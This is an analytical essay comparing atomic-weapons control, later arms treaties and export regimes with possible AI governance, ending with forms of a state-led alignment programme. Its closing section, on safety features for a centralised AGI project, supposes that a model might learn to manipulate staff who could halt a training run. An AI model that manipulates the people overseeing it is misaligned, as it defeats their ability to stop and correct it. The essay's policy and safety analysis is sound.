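In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy in their *Agreed Declaration between the US, UK and Canada on Atomic Energy* (1945). The American government then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, to design a system of control. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), divides atomic work into "safe" activities, which countries could conduct themselves, and "dangerous" ones, which an international Atomic Development Authority would run, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material.

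The consultants did not want to rely on inspectors watching national plants, because a country could legally build a plant for power and later turn it to weapons, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions. Under their plan, only the Authority could mine uranium, so any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government seizing those on its own territory would gain no great advantage and would alert everyone else. The argument for giving up the monopoly was that it would end anyway. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the plan became known, expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years.

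Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, changed how it would be enforced. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. He was asking the Soviet Union to give up its main protection in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the speech revolutionary in its proposals and accurate in its fears.

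Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative, a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy their existing bombs within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The two plans differed most in the order of events. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its territory and surrender its mines while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. On 30 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The American plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

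Baruch's changes made the plan easier to refuse, but they probably did not prevent an agreement. Holloway began researching the Soviet project sympathetic to Bohr's hope that openness would lead to cooperation, but came to think that Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case. The American monopoly worried Stalin more than the weapon itself, and a Soviet bomb was the obvious way to end it. Holloway still thinks that Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb in July 1945, since Stalin already knew about it and an honest conversation might have reduced the mistrust. The two governments did not discuss the substance of atomic control between Hiroshima and June 1946. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted controls may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That is a reasonable reading, although a more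 modest scheme would also have had to overcome Stalin's desire for a bomb.

While diplomats argued in New York, Congress ended existing cooperation by passing the McMahon Act of August 1946, which barred the government from sharing restricted atomic information with any other country, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the 1944 promise of full collaboration after the war or about the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt had kept secret. Britain had left the building of the large plants to the United States and now could not learn from it how to build them. In January 1947 Britain decided to make its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. It might well have made one without the Act, but the Act removed a strong reason not to.

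Britain had a claim on the Trust's uranium. A 1946 proposal in the files of the US State Department would have split the ore equally between Britain and the United States. In January 1948 Britain let the Americans take most of the new supply, and gave up its right to consent to the bomb's use, in return for a limited exchange of information. An ally that agrees to depend on another country's programme therefore needs something to bargain with and terms that the other country's legislature has seen.

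### How long officials expected the monopoly to last

The value of all these measures depended on how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and American officials tried hard to predict this. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, collects many of their forecasts. The table adds others from Steury and the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948).

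| Forecaster | When | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if built in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| US central intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
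| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| *Actual test* | | *29 August 1949* |

Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks. In July 1948 the CIA expected the American nuclear monopoly to last about five more years, but it ended thirteen months later. The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later said the estimate was off by only a "few months", according to the National Security Archive, but that is true only of the earliest date the CIA had thought possible.

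People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have the bomb. Groves expected a long delay because he knew how much of the known uranium the Trust controlled. He also knew more than the other forecasters about Soviet spying, but seems to have left it out of his estimate. Others kept predicting "five years" as time passed, often without saying whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Hardly anyone allowed for Stalin putting the bomb ahead of rebuilding a ruined country.

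The CIA had evidence that should have corrected the error. From late 1946 an engineer reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld in East Germany was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use outside the nuclear industry, and this much could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts discounted the reports because the Soviet Union's known uranium reserves, which they had estimated from pre-war geological surveys, were too small to support such a programme. Their confidence in the ore controls led them to dismiss evidence that the controls were failing. Five days before the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

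American and British scientists had made the opposite mistake about Germany. Many joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would have the bomb first. But the German government decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb project, and the work it did support probably never involved more than about 1,000 people. A government can give up safety margins to race a rival that is not really competing, and then relax while another catches up.

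### What carries over to AI

Breit's committee needed the consent of journal editors and a fairly small number of academic physicists. A government that wanted AI companies to withhold dangerous findings would deal with firms that compete for customers and already keep their best methods from one another. The closest atomic parallel to this competition is Joliot's fear of losing credit and funding. Szilard's answers to that fear still make sense. Journals' submission dates would protect a discoverer's claim to have been first, and Szilard later suggested extra pay for young physicists who could not publish. AI companies would want much larger compensation, or firm evidence that their rivals were bound by the same rules.

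Theft is a greater threat to a lead in AI than it was to the lead in atomic weapons. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but it still needed mines, reactors and years of work to make the plutonium. Counting from 1945, espionage shortened that effort by between a quarter and a half. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough compute to run them. Partly for this reason, RAND treats the governance of physical and non-physical assets as separate problems when it compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. But a stolen model goes out of date, and a thief without much compute would struggle to train its successor.

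Chips may be easier to control than uranium. The Soviet Union could find more ore by sending out geologists, but a country without advanced chips has to build an extremely difficult manufacturing industry. However, a developer can partly make up for poor chips by using more of them, much as Soviet engineers made do with poor ore. A government that relies on chip controls should therefore ask, as Groves did, what share of the total supply a rival could use if it ignored the cost. It should also look for evidence like that from Bitterfeld, such as purchases of power equipment that would make no sense if the rival were as short of chips as believed.

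The atomic and AI cases differ most in how the time is used. The United States used its monopoly mainly to build more bombs, going from nine in 1946 to fifty-six in 1948, and never devised a clear strategy for using them to win Soviet concessions. For alignment, the time is valuable in itself. The atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, slightly longer than the 47 that safety research needs at the baseline share in Gan's model. A policy that delayed AI rivals for as long, without stopping them, would therefore succeed if the government used its lead for safety research and that research were as productive as Gan assumes.

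A rival may not believe that a secret American AI programme is meant for safety. If it hoarded chips and protected its discoveries, it would look much the same from outside whether it sought alignment or dominance. Stalin reacted to the American atomic monopoly without waiting to learn how Truman would use it. Publishing safety methods would help. The Manhattan Project largely lacked that option, because almost anything it shared would also have helped others build a bomb. Extracts in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* point out that future technologies may do no visible harm before governments have to act, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki let officials propose controls that would normally have seemed naive.

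## How long later treaties and export controls held

The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months. Several later attempts to hold back a dangerous technology lasted for decades, but that doesn't by itself show that a long AI slowdown would work. A treaty can stay in force while a member secretly ignores it, and an embargo can last for decades without having much effect. The table compares seven arrangements by how long they held and what they slowed.

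| Arrangement | What it slowed, and by how much | Checks | How long it held | Why it ended or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc | Soviet technology, which stayed 5 to 10 years behind, though only partly because of the embargo | National licences and customs | 1949 to 1994 | The Cold War ended |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons, to nine countries so far | International inspectors | Since 1970 | Most members gain from it |
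| START and New START | US and Russian long-range warheads, to 1,550 deployed on each side | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections | 1994 to 2009, 2011 to 2026 | War in Ukraine, and no successor |
| Iran nuclear deal | The time Iran needed to make material for a bomb, from two or three months to about a year | International inspectors | 2016 to 2018 | The United States left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Uncertain, since the Soviet programme grew | None | Since 1975, on paper | Membership costs little |
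| Montreal Protocol | Use of ozone-destroying chemicals, by about 99% | National reports, air measurements | Since 1989 | Substitutes, money, trade penalties |
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | Some genetic experiments, by about seven months | Colleagues and funders | July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists agreed on safety rules |

### CoCom's leaks and the Soviet lag

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep arms and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty. The United States was the only one of its 17 members that tried to control where goods went after their first sale abroad, as Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

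A great deal of controlled technology still reached the Soviet Union. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West internal records of the Soviet effort to obtain Western technology. According to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, Soviet agencies met more than 3,500 requests from industrial ministries for Western equipment and documents between 1976 and 1980, about half of all such requests. Roughly 70 percent of what they obtained was subject to export controls. The share was much the same in the next five years, when the controls were stricter. The officials who compiled these records may have exaggerated their success, but Western investigations also found plenty of smuggling. One West German dealer, Richard Mueller, at one point had more than 75 companies buying for the Soviet Union.

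Some restricted goods got through without being smuggled. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools that made its submarines quieter. Norway's trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's registered them as older models that CoCom did not cover.

Yet the Soviet Union did not catch up. In 1987 the National Academies judged it 5 to 10 years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and saw no sign that the gap was closing. Soviet engineers who took apart a Western chip still lacked the factory to make it. Soviet organisations also bid against each other for the same IBM computers, so a weapons plant might compete with a truck factory and the state tourism agency. Copying may have widened the gap by tying Soviet industry to designs that were already out of date when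 they arrived.

This makes it hard to say how many of those years the embargo caused. A thesis by Cappiello (2010) concludes that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. The harm to the United States is clearer. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported the National Academies' estimate that the country lost 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year to the controls, which also strained its alliances. In its full report, *Balancing the National Interest*, the National Academies panel still considered controls appropriate when allies applied them together. It objected mainly to American rules that went beyond what the allies enforced.

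The panel worried less about individual computers than about "keystone equipment", such as precision grinders for ball bearings, because a few such machines let a country produce large quantities of other hardware. Stolen model weights are similar because the thief can make unlimited copies. Export controls are also harder to use against China than they were against the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry note that China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, and that it recruits engineers from leading foreign chip companies.

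### Safeguards and the time needed to make a bomb

Whereas CoCom tried to limit a rival's access to technology, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricts most of its own members. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.

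The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material with which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. The table compares those estimates with the timeliness goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which are the agency's targets for how quickly it should detect a sudden theft or diversion.

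| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly. Even so, a country that diverted pure metal could finish the parts weeks before the date by which inspectors aim to detect the diversion. For the other materials, the detection goal is close to the longest conversion time, so inspectors would often be just in time at best. An AI agreement would need similar estimates of how much compute is worth hiding and how quickly someone could use it to produce a dangerous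 model.

The worst failures happened outside the declared sites. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), inspectors learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, part of it near facilities they had been visiting. In response, the IAEA wrote an additional protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and access. By 2024, 137 countries had one in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency could vouch for all the nuclear material in only 75 of them, and in 61 others only for what the government had declared.

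The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good overall record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but today there are nine. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb. Of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a ban on superintelligence could not allow even one such exception.

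The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers was designed to gain a definite amount of time. Its negotiators expected it to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. To do this, Iran would remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium. Other governments would then have more time to act before a breakout became decisive.

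The Iran nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Trump objected that the main restrictions would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021. By early 2023 it could have produced enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days, according to a senior Pentagon official. It also restricted inspections. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, European governments triggered the return of United Nations sanctions that September, and a wider war began in February 2026.

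The Iran nuclear deal collapsed because a new US government withdrew from it, not because of secret cheating that inspectors in Iran could have caught. Iran could rebuild its enrichment program quickly because it had kept its engineers and many of its centrifuges. An AI agreement that left idle chips in place would have the same weakness.

### START outlived its inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, after nine years of on-and-off negotiation. It limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Its successor, New START, entered into force in February 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total. According to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, each side could make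 18 inspections a year. The two sides also exchanged data every six months.

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped sharing data. The limits roughly held anyway. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government found no large-scale Russian breach, although Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. American intelligence based that judgement on satellites and other remote sensing. Both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that the limits would last, so exceeding them by much would have been slow and expensive.

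New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, but the United States let the date pass without a reply. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the two governments were not talking at all, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) covers the Kremlin's complaint in September that talks should already have begun. Two months later Putin, Trump and Xi agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article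 for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but their agreement doesn't limit any weapons.

New START had left roughly 3,500 warheads in reserve, according to RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the deployed arsenals of the United States and Russia could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as they could. Loading bombers would take days or weeks, submarines many months and some missile silos years. These delays slow an arms race for a while after a nuclear treaty ends, but an AI developer with working chips and a saved model could resume a paused training run almost immediately.

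Russia now refuses to discuss nuclear limits separately from its wider quarrel with the United States, and in 2024 China suspended nuclear talks over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. The same disputes could disrupt an AI agreement between the United States and China.

### Agreements without inspectors

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful of the seven. Countries signed it in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99 percent. Manufacturers were developing substitutes, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's view that environmental treaties work when their terms give countries their own reasons to join and comply.

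Even this treaty had a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down and emissions fell. The violation lasted several years but did limited damage because the ozone layer changes slowly. A hidden AI project could do far more damage in that time. Frontier AI also has no obvious substitute, although specialised systems could replace some of its uses.

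During the recombinant-DNA moratorium, scientists paused some experiments to work on safety. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including ones that would insert genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that increased with the risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

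No violation of the seven-month moratorium has come to light. The field was small, a few public bodies paid for much of it, and everyone expected the pause to be short. By Greenblatt's estimate, a leading AI company might also have seven months for alignment work. But Berg's colleagues already knew how to contain microbes, and the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared. A pause of that length would do less for AI alignment because researchers still lack a method they trust.

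The Biological Weapons Convention failed much more seriously. It has banned biological weapons since 1975 but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the truth came out only after a senior scientist defected in 1989 and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

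This is a good example for sceptics of arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile governments will not limit what they consider essential, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. The claim about overlooking violations fits New START less well, since the United States publicly accused Russia of non-compliance and withheld its own data in return. In 2001 the United States itself rejected a plan to add inspections to the biological treaty, partly to protect its commercial and biodefence secrets.

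### Why inspection can threaten security

Rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though doing so would save them the cost of an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that countries refuse to give inspectors unrestricted access because inspectors who can confirm compliance may also learn where to attack. Such access could dispel each side's fear that the other will cheat secretly, which is the usual explanation for why agreements are rare.

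Their model has one country that may arm and another that watches it. In each period a secret effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. *G* is what the first country gains by arming, and *S* is the most that the second can offer it for complying. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

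The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, either through detection or because its new weapons become visible. The right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose *S* is 5, *G* is 20 and *k* is 0.5. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success per period, monitoring must catch at least 22 percent of failed attempts to deter cheating. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the minimum rises to 63 percent. If faster AI research raised the chance of success in this way, much closer inspection would be needed.

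Closer inspection also reveals more information of military value. Beyond some point, the inspecting country would rather use that information than keep the agreement, so the other country will not allow inspection that close. A deal is possible only if less intrusive inspection is enough to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a country was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Gan's model of an AI agreement includes the resources that monitoring uses but not this risk to security, so it may be too optimistic about close inspection.

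Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear the inspections, because the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials concluded from the obstruction that Iraq was hiding weapons. The inspections never reassured them, which contributed to the war of 2003.

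Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly to hide how weak its forces were. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, they limited how much inspections would reveal. They dropped an American demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere" and settled for close monitoring of a limited number of sites. One sensor could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

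Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the arming was caused by fear of inspection. Hitler, for example, would hardly have accepted lasting limits on German forces under any inspection scheme. But the argument explains both agreements and failures, and it applies to AI companies' data centres, which hold commercial secrets and sometimes military work. A great deal therefore depends on the technical question of whether inspectors could check AI chips without learning much else.

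### The trouble with choosing precedents

If Coe and Vaynman are right, the surviving treaties are a biased sample. Governments signed them where checking compliance was fairly easy or revealed little, so their success is weaker evidence about cases where checking is hard. Timing may also bias the sample, since Vaynman argues in a later book that leadership changes and social unrest can open the way to agreements, which means some treaties exist partly because of lucky timing. Looking only at treaties can also make restraint seem rarer than it is, because a government that quietly decides against a weapon leaves no treaty to study.

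People can also choose precedents that suit their view of an AI treaty, such as the Montreal Protocol if they favour one or Soviet anthrax if they oppose it. The annotated draft treaty cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as a case of governments stopping a technology early. That ban covers the use and transfer of such lasers, as the annotations acknowledge, but not their testing. It also required armies to give up something few of them badly wanted.

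A better method is to compare the features that made checking easy or hard. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production needs a few large plants that inspectors can watch, whereas a country could assemble the weapons quickly at many military bases. Counting chips in large data centres resembles checking the first ban, and finding out what the chips are computing is closer to checking the second. The nuclear record therefore supports a limit on the number of chips better than a limit on what they compute.

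Several of the seven cases also differ from an AI halt because they did not call for the leaders to stop. CoCom and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading countries continue their own work. START reduced the number of weapons while both sides designed new ones. The biological convention and the moratorium did call for everyone at the frontier to stop, but the convention was secretly violated on a huge scale and the moratorium lasted seven months.

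### Rivals in a coalition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepts that non-proliferation is a poor model for its proposed halt, because the halt would bind the superpowers too. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) suggests wartime alliances between rivals instead. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with Stalin as soon as Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output. MIRI argues that if the American and Chinese governments saw superintelligence as a comparable threat, they could put their rivalry aside and make large sacrifices to stop it.

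This explains, better than the nuclear treaties do, why governments might accept an agreement that requires such large sacrifices. But most of MIRI's examples began when an army had already invaded or was on its way. In August 1939 Britain and France were negotiating with Stalin about the German threat, which all three governments could see coming, but he signed a pact with Hitler instead. MIRI expects the danger from AI to become clearer with time, though this may not happen until it is too late to act.

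Unlike an invading army, superintelligence also tempts governments, because each may hope to build and control it. MIRI acknowledges that some powerful actors will find building it attractive whatever the risks, and wants the coalition to make that impossible. Even real allies have kept some advantages to themselves, as when the United States and Britain hid the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union while all three were fighting Germany.

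The seven coalitions MIRI cites lasted between two and ten years by its dates, with a median of four. Several members left early or turned on their partners. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottomans in 1573, Russia left the First World War before it ended, and Chinese Nationalist and Communist troops were fighting each other by 1941. Most of the coalitions ended because they had won, so their short duration does not prove that they would have broken up otherwise. MIRI says coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and the threat from AI would remain until researchers solved alignment. Still, none of the seven kept rivals cooperating for the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might need.

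A planned slowdown of about ten years, like Plan A, is closer to how long past treaties and export controls have held. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites what happened to New START and the Iran deal as a reason to finish the work within a decade or two, before the agreement collapses. Governments that expected to need longer would have to give members reasons to stay after the initial alarm faded, as the Montreal Protocol did through funding and trade measures.

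## Choosing the form of a state-led alignment programme

A government that sponsors alignment research can give grants to outside researchers, run a national project in secure facilities, or build a project with other governments. The table compares the three forms.

| | Grants to outside researchers | National project | Project run by several governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £27 million in the main British fund | Several billion dollars, in a 2023 proposal | Members' investments, enough for much larger training runs |
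| Access to frontier models | Whatever companies agree to give | Full, because the project houses the models | Full, but with the weights split among members |
| Effect on the race | Slight | Could end it at home and intensify it abroad | Could end it among members, but not with outsiders |
| Ability to stop development | None | Strong on paper | Strong if each founder can switch off the compute |

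Grants are the easiest form of programme to start and end. A government that doesn't know how hard alignment will be can start with them and still set up a larger project later, whereas a state monopoly on frontier AI would be very hard to undo. But grants don't slow AI developers down, so they gain time only if the government combines them with other measures.

### What governments fund in 2026

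The American government's flagship AI research programme, the Genesis Mission, uses AI to speed up science and is not about alignment. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to it in July 2026. Huxiu's *美国启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the mission's 278 projects cover fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. The programme drops weak projects quickly, as a venture capitalist would, and some scientists fear that this will harm long-term basic research. An alignment programme run the same way would favour questions that can be answered quickly.

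Britain's Alignment Project has £27 million (about $36 million), less than 1 percent of the Genesis sum. The White House had called for similar funding a week before the British launch in July 2025 (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). In October 2026 a new American body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report, rather than a research programme, on AI risks that include the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

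The British government has since promised another £120 million in its October budget to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, without saying how much of it will go to alignment. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, also supports work on mathematical proofs that an AI system is safe, according to its *Funded projects*. Canada and Australia contribute to the Alignment Project through their own AI safety institutes. None of these figures covers China, so we cannot tell from them which government spends most on alignment.

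### Grants to outside researchers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project with just over £15 million. The later increase to £27 million included £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other partners include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charities. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied, and AISI chose 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Grantees can also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models and help from AISI's researchers.

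In one project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language, so that people can follow the reasoning. In another, a team of economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, and what such systems should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method with more predictable outcomes. They will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, so a grant for alignment may also make AI more capable.

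AISI's announcement describes what the grantees plan to do, so it is too early to judge the fund by its findings. The fund's continuity is already in doubt. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the British government promised a second round for summer 2026. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Such gaps badly harm research that has to be done in sequence, because a team that loses its funding after the first step may never take the next one.

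Access is a bigger weakness. AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models, so it relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They think AISI has been highly effective, but that the early access it relies on is under threat. A company could withdraw access just when its models became most worrying. The companies' donations may also make it awkward for AISI to publish harsh judgements of them.

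A government could offer compute and early research results to companies that share their models and accept limits on development, but the Alignment Project is far too small for such a bargain. OpenAI gives the project more than five times the maximum grant it awards, so the company would have little reason to slow development to receive one. A government would have to offer frontier companies something they lack, such as access to secure sites or permission to sell to public services, or else require disclosure by law.

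### A national project in secure facilities

The economist Samuel Hammond called for a much more forceful approach in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). Under his proposal, the American government would compel the leading companies to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. It would also build data centres with no connection to outside networks, where the companies would have to train risky models and work together on alignment. Outside scientists could study the insides of large models, and the government would get computing power for its own AI.

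Hammond sorts AI development into three tiers, like those for biological laboratories. Companies could carry on with low-risk work, such as building products on existing models. For medium-risk work, they would have to disclose their plans, accept audits and keep their models' weights private. They could do the riskiest training only in government data centres. Hammond's example of medium risk was a model slightly stronger than GPT-4. Commercial models passed that level long ago, and Hammond accepts that officials would have to keep revising the limits.

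The proposal's estimated cost is several billion dollars, compared with $24 billion in 2023 money for the original Manhattan Project. Hammond argues for public funding because companies have little reason to train an expensive model that is easier to understand but performs worse. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons of the older GPT-2, only about 1,000 explanations accounted for at least 80 percent of what a neuron did. Methods have advanced since then, but the argument about incentives still holds.

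More money for compute might achieve less than Hammond hopes if, as Gan assumes, it brings diminishing returns. A national project could make a greater difference by controlling the pace of development. It could also reward companies for passing its safety checks by giving them access to government compute and shared results.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a more extreme case, in which the American government takes direct control of all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. The report describes how to make this less dangerous, without judging whether it would be wise. It mentions four priorities but lists only three: to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to keep the option of giving up rapid development, and to plan from the start for what happens once AGI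 exists. It then proposes seven safety features.

| Safety feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports on dangerous capabilities, an emergency channel and protection for dissenters |
| Pause protocols | Limits that trigger a halt, and a way for technical staff to stop a training run |
| Board oversight | Technical experts whom Congress empowers to block key decisions |
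| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Tracking of rivals, and plans for crises such as stolen weights |
| Verification project | Technology for checking compliance with a future international agreement |
| Automated research plan | Limits on AI that does AI research, and an agenda for using it on safety |

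Any technical worker who suspected imminent danger could have a senior colleague on duty stop a training run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The worker might then have to justify the halt within an hour, and a credible warning would reach the board within several more hours. A saboteur could abuse this power, but only briefly, because longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. Toyota gives everyone on its production lines a similar power to stop work.

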